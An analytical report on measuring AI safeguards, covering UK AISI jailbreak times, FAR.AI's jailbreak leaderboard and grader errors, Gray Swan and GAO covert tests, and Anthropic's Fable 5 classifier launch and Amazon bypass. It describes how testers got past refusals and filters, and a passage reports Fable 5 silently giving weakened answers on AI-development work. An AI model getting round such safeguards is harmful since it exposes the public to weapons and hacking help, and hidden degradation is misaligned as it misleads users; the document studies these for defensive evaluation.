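Government testers are a useful check on bounty programs because they are specialists who don't depend on prize money. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

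The institute measures the strength of safeguards by the expert time needed to find such a jailbreak. It usually doesn't name the models. The table combines the institute's published figures, one result that OpenAI published, and figures from a talk by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team.

| Model | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biology | 10 minutes |
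| Unnamed model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| Unnamed recent model | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same recent model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent model from another company | Biology | About 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |

The first two rows are the most widely quoted. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release, describes the change from minutes to hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". There was real progress, but the two times measure different work. Testers of the older model only had to find and apply an attack that was already public, while testers of the newer one had to develop their own. If the older model's developer had blocked that public attack, breaking the model would also have taken longer, perhaps much longer. Each figure also comes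 from a single test of a single model.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies called hours a "pretty rough metric". The talk also shows that protection was uneven within a single model, which took about 30 times as long to break on biology as on other harmful requests. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the two generations. Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in specific safeguards, including separate classifiers, rather than to smarter models. In a public contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

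#### OpenAI

OpenAI says UK AISI began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Davies has said that the team found attacks on both systems and worked with the company to fix them, but he did not specify how many hours it took to find the attacks on either system.

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity in six hours. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for a break of the newest ChatGPT, presumably the same one. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute for a retest had a configuration error, so the institute couldn't check whether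 the final version worked. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute was still finding universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch.

GPT-5.5 did better against OpenAI's other outside testers. Biology experts could jailbreak the main model with sustained effort, but the safety reasoner caught the most serious of these jailbreaks. In both biology and cybersecurity, the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that the campaigns had found and OpenAI had verified. This shows that the fixes worked on known attacks, but it's much weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI had adjusted the safeguards after seeing these attacks.

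OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another round of red teaming for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't report how long any break took. It does report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the tests used prepared attacks, so they don't show how long an expert would now need to break the safeguards. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could at least make such results easier to compare.

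#### Anthropic and Google

Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for red teaming versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but don't report how long the testers took or which versions they broke. The published red-teaming hours for Anthropic's systems therefore come from its own bounty programs. CAISI has also worked with OpenAI on the security of AI agents.

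FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its testers broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, but not how long it took.

### What hours without a break can show

The published figures count hours in two different ways. The 1,736 hours for Anthropic's latest system are the combined effort of everyone who attacked it, including those who failed. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are the time it took to develop one successful attack. By the second measure, Anthropic's system lasted 30 hours, five times as long as GPT-5.5, rather than nearly 300 times. The testers, questions and success criteria also differed.

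Combined hours can be misleading in another way. The 183 active testers in the 2025 program spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of 26 hours each. In the later tests, people who found universal jailbreaks reported needing an average of 27 hours for one system and 100 for another, so many of the 183 may have stopped too early to find one. A hundred people who each spend a day trying familiar tricks will log more hours than one expert who works for a month, but they are less likely to find anything new.

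Pay is a rough measure of how much incentive testers had. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the 2025 program, about $20 per estimated hour, and $55,000 in the public challenge, about $15 per hour. Most participants earned little or nothing, since nearly all the money went to successful reports. These are low rates for security specialists, and someone who could reliably break such systems might prefer steadier work. Sharma and colleagues also note that testers got their reward as soon as they reached half the detail of an unrestricted model, so they had no reason to improve an attack further. Anthropic later added a small bonus for answers with at least three quarters of the detail.

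In some respects the tests were easier than a real attack. Testers knew how the system worked and learned which of their answers had passed, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test an answer in practice. Real users also risk losing their accounts. Testers made about 114 attempts per hour on Anthropic's latest system, and an ordinary account that triggered the classifiers nearly that often would probably be reviewed long before 30 hours had passed. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the week-long public challenge, but in normal operation it could have investigated the most persistent users and patched weaknesses as they appeared. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its own staff to develop a similar attack.

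These protections matter less once someone has a working jailbreak. The hours measure how long it takes to find one for the first time, and a person who copies it can skip that work, as in the ten-minute jailbreak in UK AISI's tests. For a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, even 100 hours of preparation would add little.

Attackers also have no fixed limit on the effort they can put in. Participants in the public challenge spent 3,700 hours in a single week, more than twice what Anthropic's testers spent on its latest system. Once a classifier is deployed, attackers have much longer than a week to work on it, and they can share what they learn.

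Finally, a red-teaming result can go out of date when the main model changes, even if the classifier doesn't. Complicated jailbreaks have often made models less capable, which limits the harm somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, and found that this loss shrinks as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost under 8% when it could reason at length. A jailbreak that falls short of the half-detail mark today because it impairs the model's answers could pass the same test on a more capable model behind the same classifier.

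## Standardized attacks on several developers' models

Human red teamers usually attack one developer's system, and the questions, rewards and rules differ between exercises, so the results rarely show which developer's safeguards are stronger. Several organizations now run standardized tests on models from different developers. These tests score the whole protected system, not the classifiers alone.

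### 1,500 attacks on four models

The most detailed comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which FAR.AI launched in July 2026. It includes 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. None of these attacks adapts to the model's answers, which allows a fair comparison between models but leaves out automated methods that keep revising a prompt until it works.

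The team tested the attacks with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. Trying every attack with every goal on four models would take over two million answers, so the team screened the attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain.

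| Round | Goals per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passed the third round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The screening should miss few universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing the first round.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
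|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain. The expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones (77% versus 6% for Grok 4.5). Both sets of attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

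In the full results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for the model in biology. These results don't support the statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

FAR.AI also used its attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to withstand known and easily found jailbreaks of these types. FAR.AI considers this achievable with defenses that other developers already run. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not meet the standard. Passing is weaker evidence about a model's security than failing. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, yet UK AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for its cybersecurity safeguards. FAR.AI had also previously red-teamed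 versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may already have fixed some of the weaknesses that these attacks exploit.

The order may have changed since July. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from the security company F5 rank the newer Grok 4.7 third for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. That ranking isn't specific to weapons or cyberattacks, so it is only weak evidence that xAI has caught up.

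### The price of a jailbreak nobody found

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average cost is the money spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. If the search finds none, this would mean dividing by zero, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to calculate a minimum. When none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share could still be up to about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 attacks on average, which gives

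cost floor = cost per request × requests per attack × (attacks tested ÷ 3).

The published lower bound on cost is $14,200, or about $43 per attack. The team assumes that an attacker needs 103 requests to confirm that an attack is universal, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one. That implies about 41 cents per request.

The published floor of $14,200 looks too high for an attacker who tries to limit spending. The team assumes that such an attacker first tries each attack with eight requests and uses the full 103 only for promising ones. Against a model that stops nearly everything, almost no attack would get past the first eight requests, so the cost would fall to about $3.30 per attack and the floor to about $1,100. But the published floor is the same whether or not the attacker screens attacks this way. It is also the same for every model, although the formula uses each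 model's own prices.

With the same screening, the team estimates costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains where it found jailbreaks. The lower floor of $1,100 is still higher than all of these, so the ranking would not change. But it doesn't support FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold.

Both floors apply only to someone who draws attacks at random from this collection, so an attacker with a better method could spend much less. They are also averages, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

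### Errors by the automated grader

FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, too many for people to check every answer, so a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers in three separate checks: whether the answer complied with the request, whether it stayed on topic, and whether it contained at least half of a list of expected harmful details. An attack counted as successful only if its answer passed all three. None of the checks tested whether the details were correct.

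Five of FAR.AI's red teamers labeled 600 answers to measure the grader's errors. The grader missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The miss rate was 28.5% before the team relabeled the answers where the human labels and the grader disagreed. The team didn't recheck the answers where they agreed, so the relabeling could only increase agreement.

These misses make the 75% cut-off much stricter than it looks. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that works on every goal will score only about 76% on average. One that works on 90% of goals will score about 69% and usually fall below the cut-off. The true numbers of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably higher than the published ones.

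The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the true jailbreaks in the sample. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would have less than a one in ten chance of reaching 54 successes out of 72. Grader error might be part of the reason random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

The grader's miss rate is unlikely to be the whole reason, because it evidently varies between attacks. The miss rate was 27% in explosives, so even a perfect jailbreak would score slightly below the cut-off on average, yet the grader still identified universal jailbreaks for both weaker models. It presumably misses fewer of the complete, detailed answers that the best attacks produce. It also identified ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

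The grader's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown. The red teamers checked 100 random answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their final labels included no true jailbreaks, so the grader had none to miss. But if only one or two of the 1,500 attacks worked, a sample of 100 answers would probably not include a successful one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a more serious problem in the opposite direction. People reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. The answers came from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders did little better than guessing.

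False alarms of this kind can make an attack look much more effective than it is. One method generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and counts a success if the grader flags any of them, so each answer is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

Graders are more reliable in ordinary use than these results suggest. The labeled answers had all been flagged already, so they excluded the obvious refusals that make up most of a typical test. The graders and models were also older. FAR.AI's results are less vulnerable to false alarms because an attack needs 54 successes in a domain, more than a few mistaken flags could produce. However, its three checks all use the same language model, so they may make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, almost all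 the graders sometimes gave the same wrong verdict.

### From one attempt to fifty

The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets a harmful answer. The chemical and biological weapons tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* cover 54 models and use jailbreaks with one or several messages. The company collects attacks through public contests and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

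A low rate per attempt can still add up to a high chance of success for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 1.4% on chemical weapons, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. The table shows the same calculation for other results from November 2026.

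| Model | Chemical, 1 attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose half of all harmful requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2.8% of the time. The average success rate is still 1.4%, but someone who makes 50 attempts at one randomly chosen request has a 38% chance of success, not the 51% that the formula predicts. In the most extreme case, 1.4% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so repeating a failed prompt never helps. But a person who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, unless the developer closes the account first.

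Success was unevenly distributed in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got 157,308 harmful answers, a success rate of 2.8% per message. If every message had the same chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, yet only 26% of them succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. Many of the others probably sent only a few messages, but the average success rate still doesn't describe either a skilled attacker or a casual one.

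Grader error also matters more when the break rate is this low. A grader that counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, as FAR.AI's did, would give a model that never broke a break rate of 2.3%. Gray Swan's grader must have a lower error rate, at least on the strongest models, because GPT-6.1 Terra, the strongest in the contest, had a break rate of 0.3%. But even an error rate of 0.5% could account for about a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% break rate.

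Gray Swan counts a single harmful answer as a break, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most goals in a domain. A model can therefore have a break rate of a few percent in Gray Swan's tests and no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's. But Gray Swan's results suggest that Google still trailed OpenAI in November, as it had in FAR.AI's tests in July.

### Covert tests by the US government

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and policy for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 to see what persistent users could get from ordinary accounts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bomb scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. In under 12 hours per platform, they got information from all four that GAO judged sufficient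 to plan and carry out an attack.

The safeguards on every platform reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but investigators got around them with common techniques. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the GAO report, notes that the investigators first tried prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only when they improvised follow-up questions based on the answers. A test that used only the prepared prompts would have given all four platforms a perfect score.

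The failure rate also depends on whether responses or platforms are counted. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and told GAO that three fell short of its policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. Counted by platform, all four failed. Both figures can be right, because a user can assemble a plan from answers that are mostly acceptable individually. A classifier that scores each exchange separately could miss such a plan even if it scored every exchange correctly.

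GAO's tests can't be used to rank the four companies, because each platform was tested only once, in one scenario, and GAO did not publish which result belonged to which company. Investigators consulted experts and checked parts of the plans, but did not carry out the plans for safety reasons. The tests also had no comparison group working with only a search engine. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, and says the danger is how quickly the platforms turned it into a plan, within hours instead of weeks or months.

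### Including harmless requests

FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's weapons tests use only harmful requests, so a system that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, also checks whether models answer harmless requests on similar subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations, one of which uses common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index covers a narrow set of harms that almost everyone condemns, including weapons, offensive hacking and child abuse.

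The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any classifiers the developers run there. It tests open models without classifiers, because anyone who downloads a model can leave them out. This realistically compares what an attacker faces, but part of a closed model's lead may come from its classifiers. An open model could also score better when a company hosts it behind a guard model.

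Some open models offer almost no resistance to attacks without added protection. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported that low-skill attacks got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the model's previous version worked unchanged.

### Did the classifier or the main model refuse?

Most of these tests can't separate the classifier's contribution from the main model's. The best clue is a side experiment by Timm and colleagues, who sent each of the 360 harmful requests ten times without a jailbreak. They recorded how often the developer's service rejected a request before the main model began to answer. An input classifier or similar filter presumably made these rejections. The table averages their two sets of requests, and an asterisk marks the domains where random search later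 found a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Cyber | 0%* | 0%* | 100% | 88% |
| Chemical | 39%* | 1%* | 100% | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%* | 0%* | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0%* | 0%* | 100% | 8% |

Random search found no universal jailbreak wherever the service rejected more than 80% of direct requests in advance. In all eight domains with an asterisk, the service rejected fewer than 40% in advance. Google and xAI both blocked most biology requests in advance, and biology is the only domain where random search failed against their models. Their filters may explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Developers that filter biology most strictly probably also train their main models hardest to refuse biology requests, and the grader missed the most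 jailbreaks in that domain.

A system can resist universal attacks without blocking many requests in advance. OpenAI's service for GPT-5.6 Sol rejected only 1% of the chemical requests before an answer began, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in that domain. Either the main model refused or another safeguard stopped the answer after it had started. The experiment counted only rejections that came before generation, so its results don't show which.

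When harmful requests were made directly, much of the protection came from the main models' own refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service rejected none of the 72 cyber requests in advance, but the system gave no harmful answers to them in ten tries each. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, seven of them technical questions about radiological and nuclear weapons. The other three models together did so for two requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness in cybersecurity therefore appeared only under attack, when its main model no longer refused consistently and no other safeguard reliably stopped the answers.

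With Claude Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic's service rejected every direct request before the main model could respond, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the main model refuses. It also doesn't measure how many harmless questions the same filter would reject.

The rejection rates also suggest that repeating a blocked request is not much use. Each set had 36 requests per domain, and all but one of the rates between 0% and 100% are multiples of 1/36, as expected if the filter blocked each request in either all ten tries or none. However, Timm and colleagues note that the filter's decisions could vary between tries.

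A proper test of the classifiers would run the same attacks with them on and off, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outside testers usually can't switch off a developer's classifiers, so they infer from error messages and the wording of refusals whether a classifier or the model itself refused. LatchBio concluded that Grok 4.6's refusals came mainly from the model. In FAR.AI's earlier test of Grok 4.5, however, the service rejected 82% of biology requests before the model answered. xAI may have changed its safeguards between the two versions, or LatchBio's disguised tasks may have passed a filter that catches direct requests.

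## Records from deployed systems

Live use shows how often safety classifiers interrupt ordinary work, which test sets and prepared attacks measure only indirectly. It also shows how developers respond when a classifier proves too strict or too weak. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented because the company released, withdrew and restored it within about three weeks in the summer of 2026, and then began to loosen its classifiers.

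### Three flag rates that can't be compared directly

Anthropic has published three figures for how often its classifiers step in.

| When | Share affected | Counted per | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 0.38% more refusals | Conversation | Chemical weapons |
| December 2025 | 0.05% flagged | Request | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| June 2026 (Fable 5) | Under 5% with a fallback | Session | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model |

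Sharma and colleagues measured the first figure on 5,000 random conversations from free and paid Claude.ai accounts, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. Anthropic later described the figure as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. Nearly all the sampled conversations must have been harmless, but the figure doesn't show whether any of the extra refusals correctly blocked a harmful query.

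For the second figure, Cunningham and colleagues ran their cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without blocking anything. The second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had escalated. Since users never saw the decisions, the trial couldn't show how people react to a block, for instance by rewording the request and trying again.

Much of the nearly eightfold drop from 0.38% to 0.05% could come from changing the unit from conversations to requests. If a conversation has eight requests and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.4% of conversations will contain at least one flag. When Cunningham and colleagues counted requests for both the older and newer designs, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%.

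Fable 5's rate is higher partly because a whole session counts if it contains a single fallback. Its classifiers also cover far more subjects than Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic tells developers that Sonnet 4.5's classifiers target only a narrow category of weapons-related content.

None of the three figures shows how much the classifiers missed, because even a classifier that catches nothing can have a low flag rate.

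An average fallback rate also doesn't show which users are affected. If 2% of sessions involve biology and every one of them triggers a fallback, biology adds only two percentage points to the overall rate, but a biologist can't use the model for work.

### The launch of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its first "Mythos-class" model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9 the company released a successor in two versions that share the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, was released to the general public.

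Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system told the user and sent the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Another classifier looked for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model.

In biology, earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of weapons questions. At the launch, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-funded groups might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos 5, for example, outperformed specialized models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. So Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many that were plainly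 harmless.

Anthropic knew this would frustrate biologists, but it decided that holding the model back for weeks or months while it built more precise classifiers would be worse for everyone else.

The launch tests were encouraging but limited. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack evaluations, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those evaluations. Participants in a bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing.

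### Complaints about false alarms

Complaints began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the loudest complaints were about a restriction on advanced AI development, which Anthropic had mentioned only in the model's long system card. When Fable 5 detected such work, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism, it apologized and agreed to make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

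Telling users when a classifier has restricted a response matters for measuring errors as well as for trust. A user who sees a fallback notice can report a false alarm or retry the request, but one whose answer is weakened without notice will probably conclude that the model is bad at the task. Hiding the restriction therefore removes one of the few ways a developer can learn about the classifier's false alarms.

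Some people also criticized the visible safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limits would get in the way of using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic acknowledged on June 12 that many users found the safeguards overly broad.

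Anthropic did not state what share of the fallbacks were false alarms. Its policy at launch was to divert most biology questions, so diverting even a harmless question about a blood test was correct under that policy.

### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

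The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, attributes the order to concern about the model's hacking ability and notes that the safeguards were supposed to block hacking.

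There is a reasonable case for that concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the public version's safety depends on its safeguards. Outside researchers found a way past them within three days of launch. An official reading the Amazon report could not have known whether the method would also give access to the model's more dangerous skills.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had released nothing dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic believed the researchers had entered only the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution, and had not reached the harmful tasks beyond it. It also argued that a general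 rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

These tests are good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers little they didn't already have. They are weaker evidence about what the method could do, because the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities the researchers tried. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

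The government and Anthropic disagreed partly because the government was concerned that a safeguard had failed, while Anthropic pointed out how little harm the failure could do. A wide safety margin makes such disagreements more likely because the classifier is then meant to block many requests whose answers are harmless, and any that get through still count as a bypass.

### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government for about two weeks and trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behavior. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

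Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company trained it specifically to stop this technique, so that recall figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks unfamiliar ones.

In exchange, the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reported this increase, but neither the magazine nor Anthropic quantified it. The effect could be large, because software engineering was one of the model's main selling points.

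A blocked request still went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit, so the repair probably did little to limit what a determined user could get for the task in the Amazon report. It helped by keeping attackers further from tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

### Fewer fallbacks in biology

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier after rewriting its constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the classifier on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional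 biology research and drug development.

Anthropic's only statement about misses was that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show how much of this content the classifier misses. If fallbacks fell from 1,000 to 150, the 850 that disappeared might all have been harmless requests, or they might include a few that were most important to catch.

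Retraining can reduce false alarms without adding misses, as it appears to have done for Anthropic's 2025 prototype. But a narrower classifier is presumably easier to evade. At launch, a harmful request had to avoid looking like biology at all. Since the August update, it may only need to look like permitted biology. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The most useful figure would therefore be recall on disguised requests before and after the update.

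FAR.AI's tests don't settle the question. Anthropic's service rejected all of FAR.AI's direct biology requests, but FAR.AI published that result in July, before the update, and the requests were not disguised. Rerunning them would be an easy first check.

### Fable 5.1 and its cybersecurity classifiers

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that changes in the release cut false positives in cybersecurity by 60%. The classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

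Some of the reduction probably came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need those searches because they often lack the source code. Much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would apparently no longer count as a bypass, although writing exploits remains off limits. Blocking the same request could be correct under June's policy but a false positive under September's.

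Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 does include evidence about misses. It reports its classifiers' recall, the share of harmful examples they catch, on a set of cybersecurity examples, and calls the result "fully" saturated, meaning that the score is at or near the maximum. How much this proves depends on the number of independent examples. If two classifiers both get perfect scores, the test also can't show whether one is better than the other.

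A second test is closer to live use. Anthropic took real traffic in which people looked for vulnerabilities, had a language model label it under the new policy, and checked what the classifiers would block. The classifiers on Claude Sonnet 5 missed some prohibited requests, so the test can detect at least some misses. However, Anthropic found the traffic with its monitoring probes, so the sample excludes any request the probes didn't recognize. The classifiers are probably most likely to miss those same requests, because their first stage is also a probe.

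Anthropic also tested the new classifiers with an automated attacker, which was allowed 400 calls to the protected model for each hacking task and could go back and try again after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and made about 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

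In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 had helped only with requests that its policy allows, so by the company's rules the classifiers made no error. Recall can't measure this kind of failure, because it counts only exchanges that the policy forbids.

### Was there a recall figure for each change?

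| Change | Evidence on false alarms | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| June 9: Fable 5 launches with a wide margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No progress on cyberattack tests without evasion |
| July 1: new cybersecurity classifier | More in coding and debugging, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked |
| August 7: narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |
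| September 1: Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity | Recall at or near the maximum on Anthropic's own test |

Two of these changes loosened the classifiers, and Anthropic published a recall figure only for the one in September. None of the figures is an estimate of recall across live traffic, which would be extremely hard to obtain. But Anthropic could have tested the old and new biology classifiers on the same labeled examples and published both results, as it did for cybersecurity. The omission is more serious in biology because the company considers a missed request there potentially catastrophic. It may have such results and keep them private so that attackers can't learn where the classifier is weak, but attackers would learn little from a single overall percentage.

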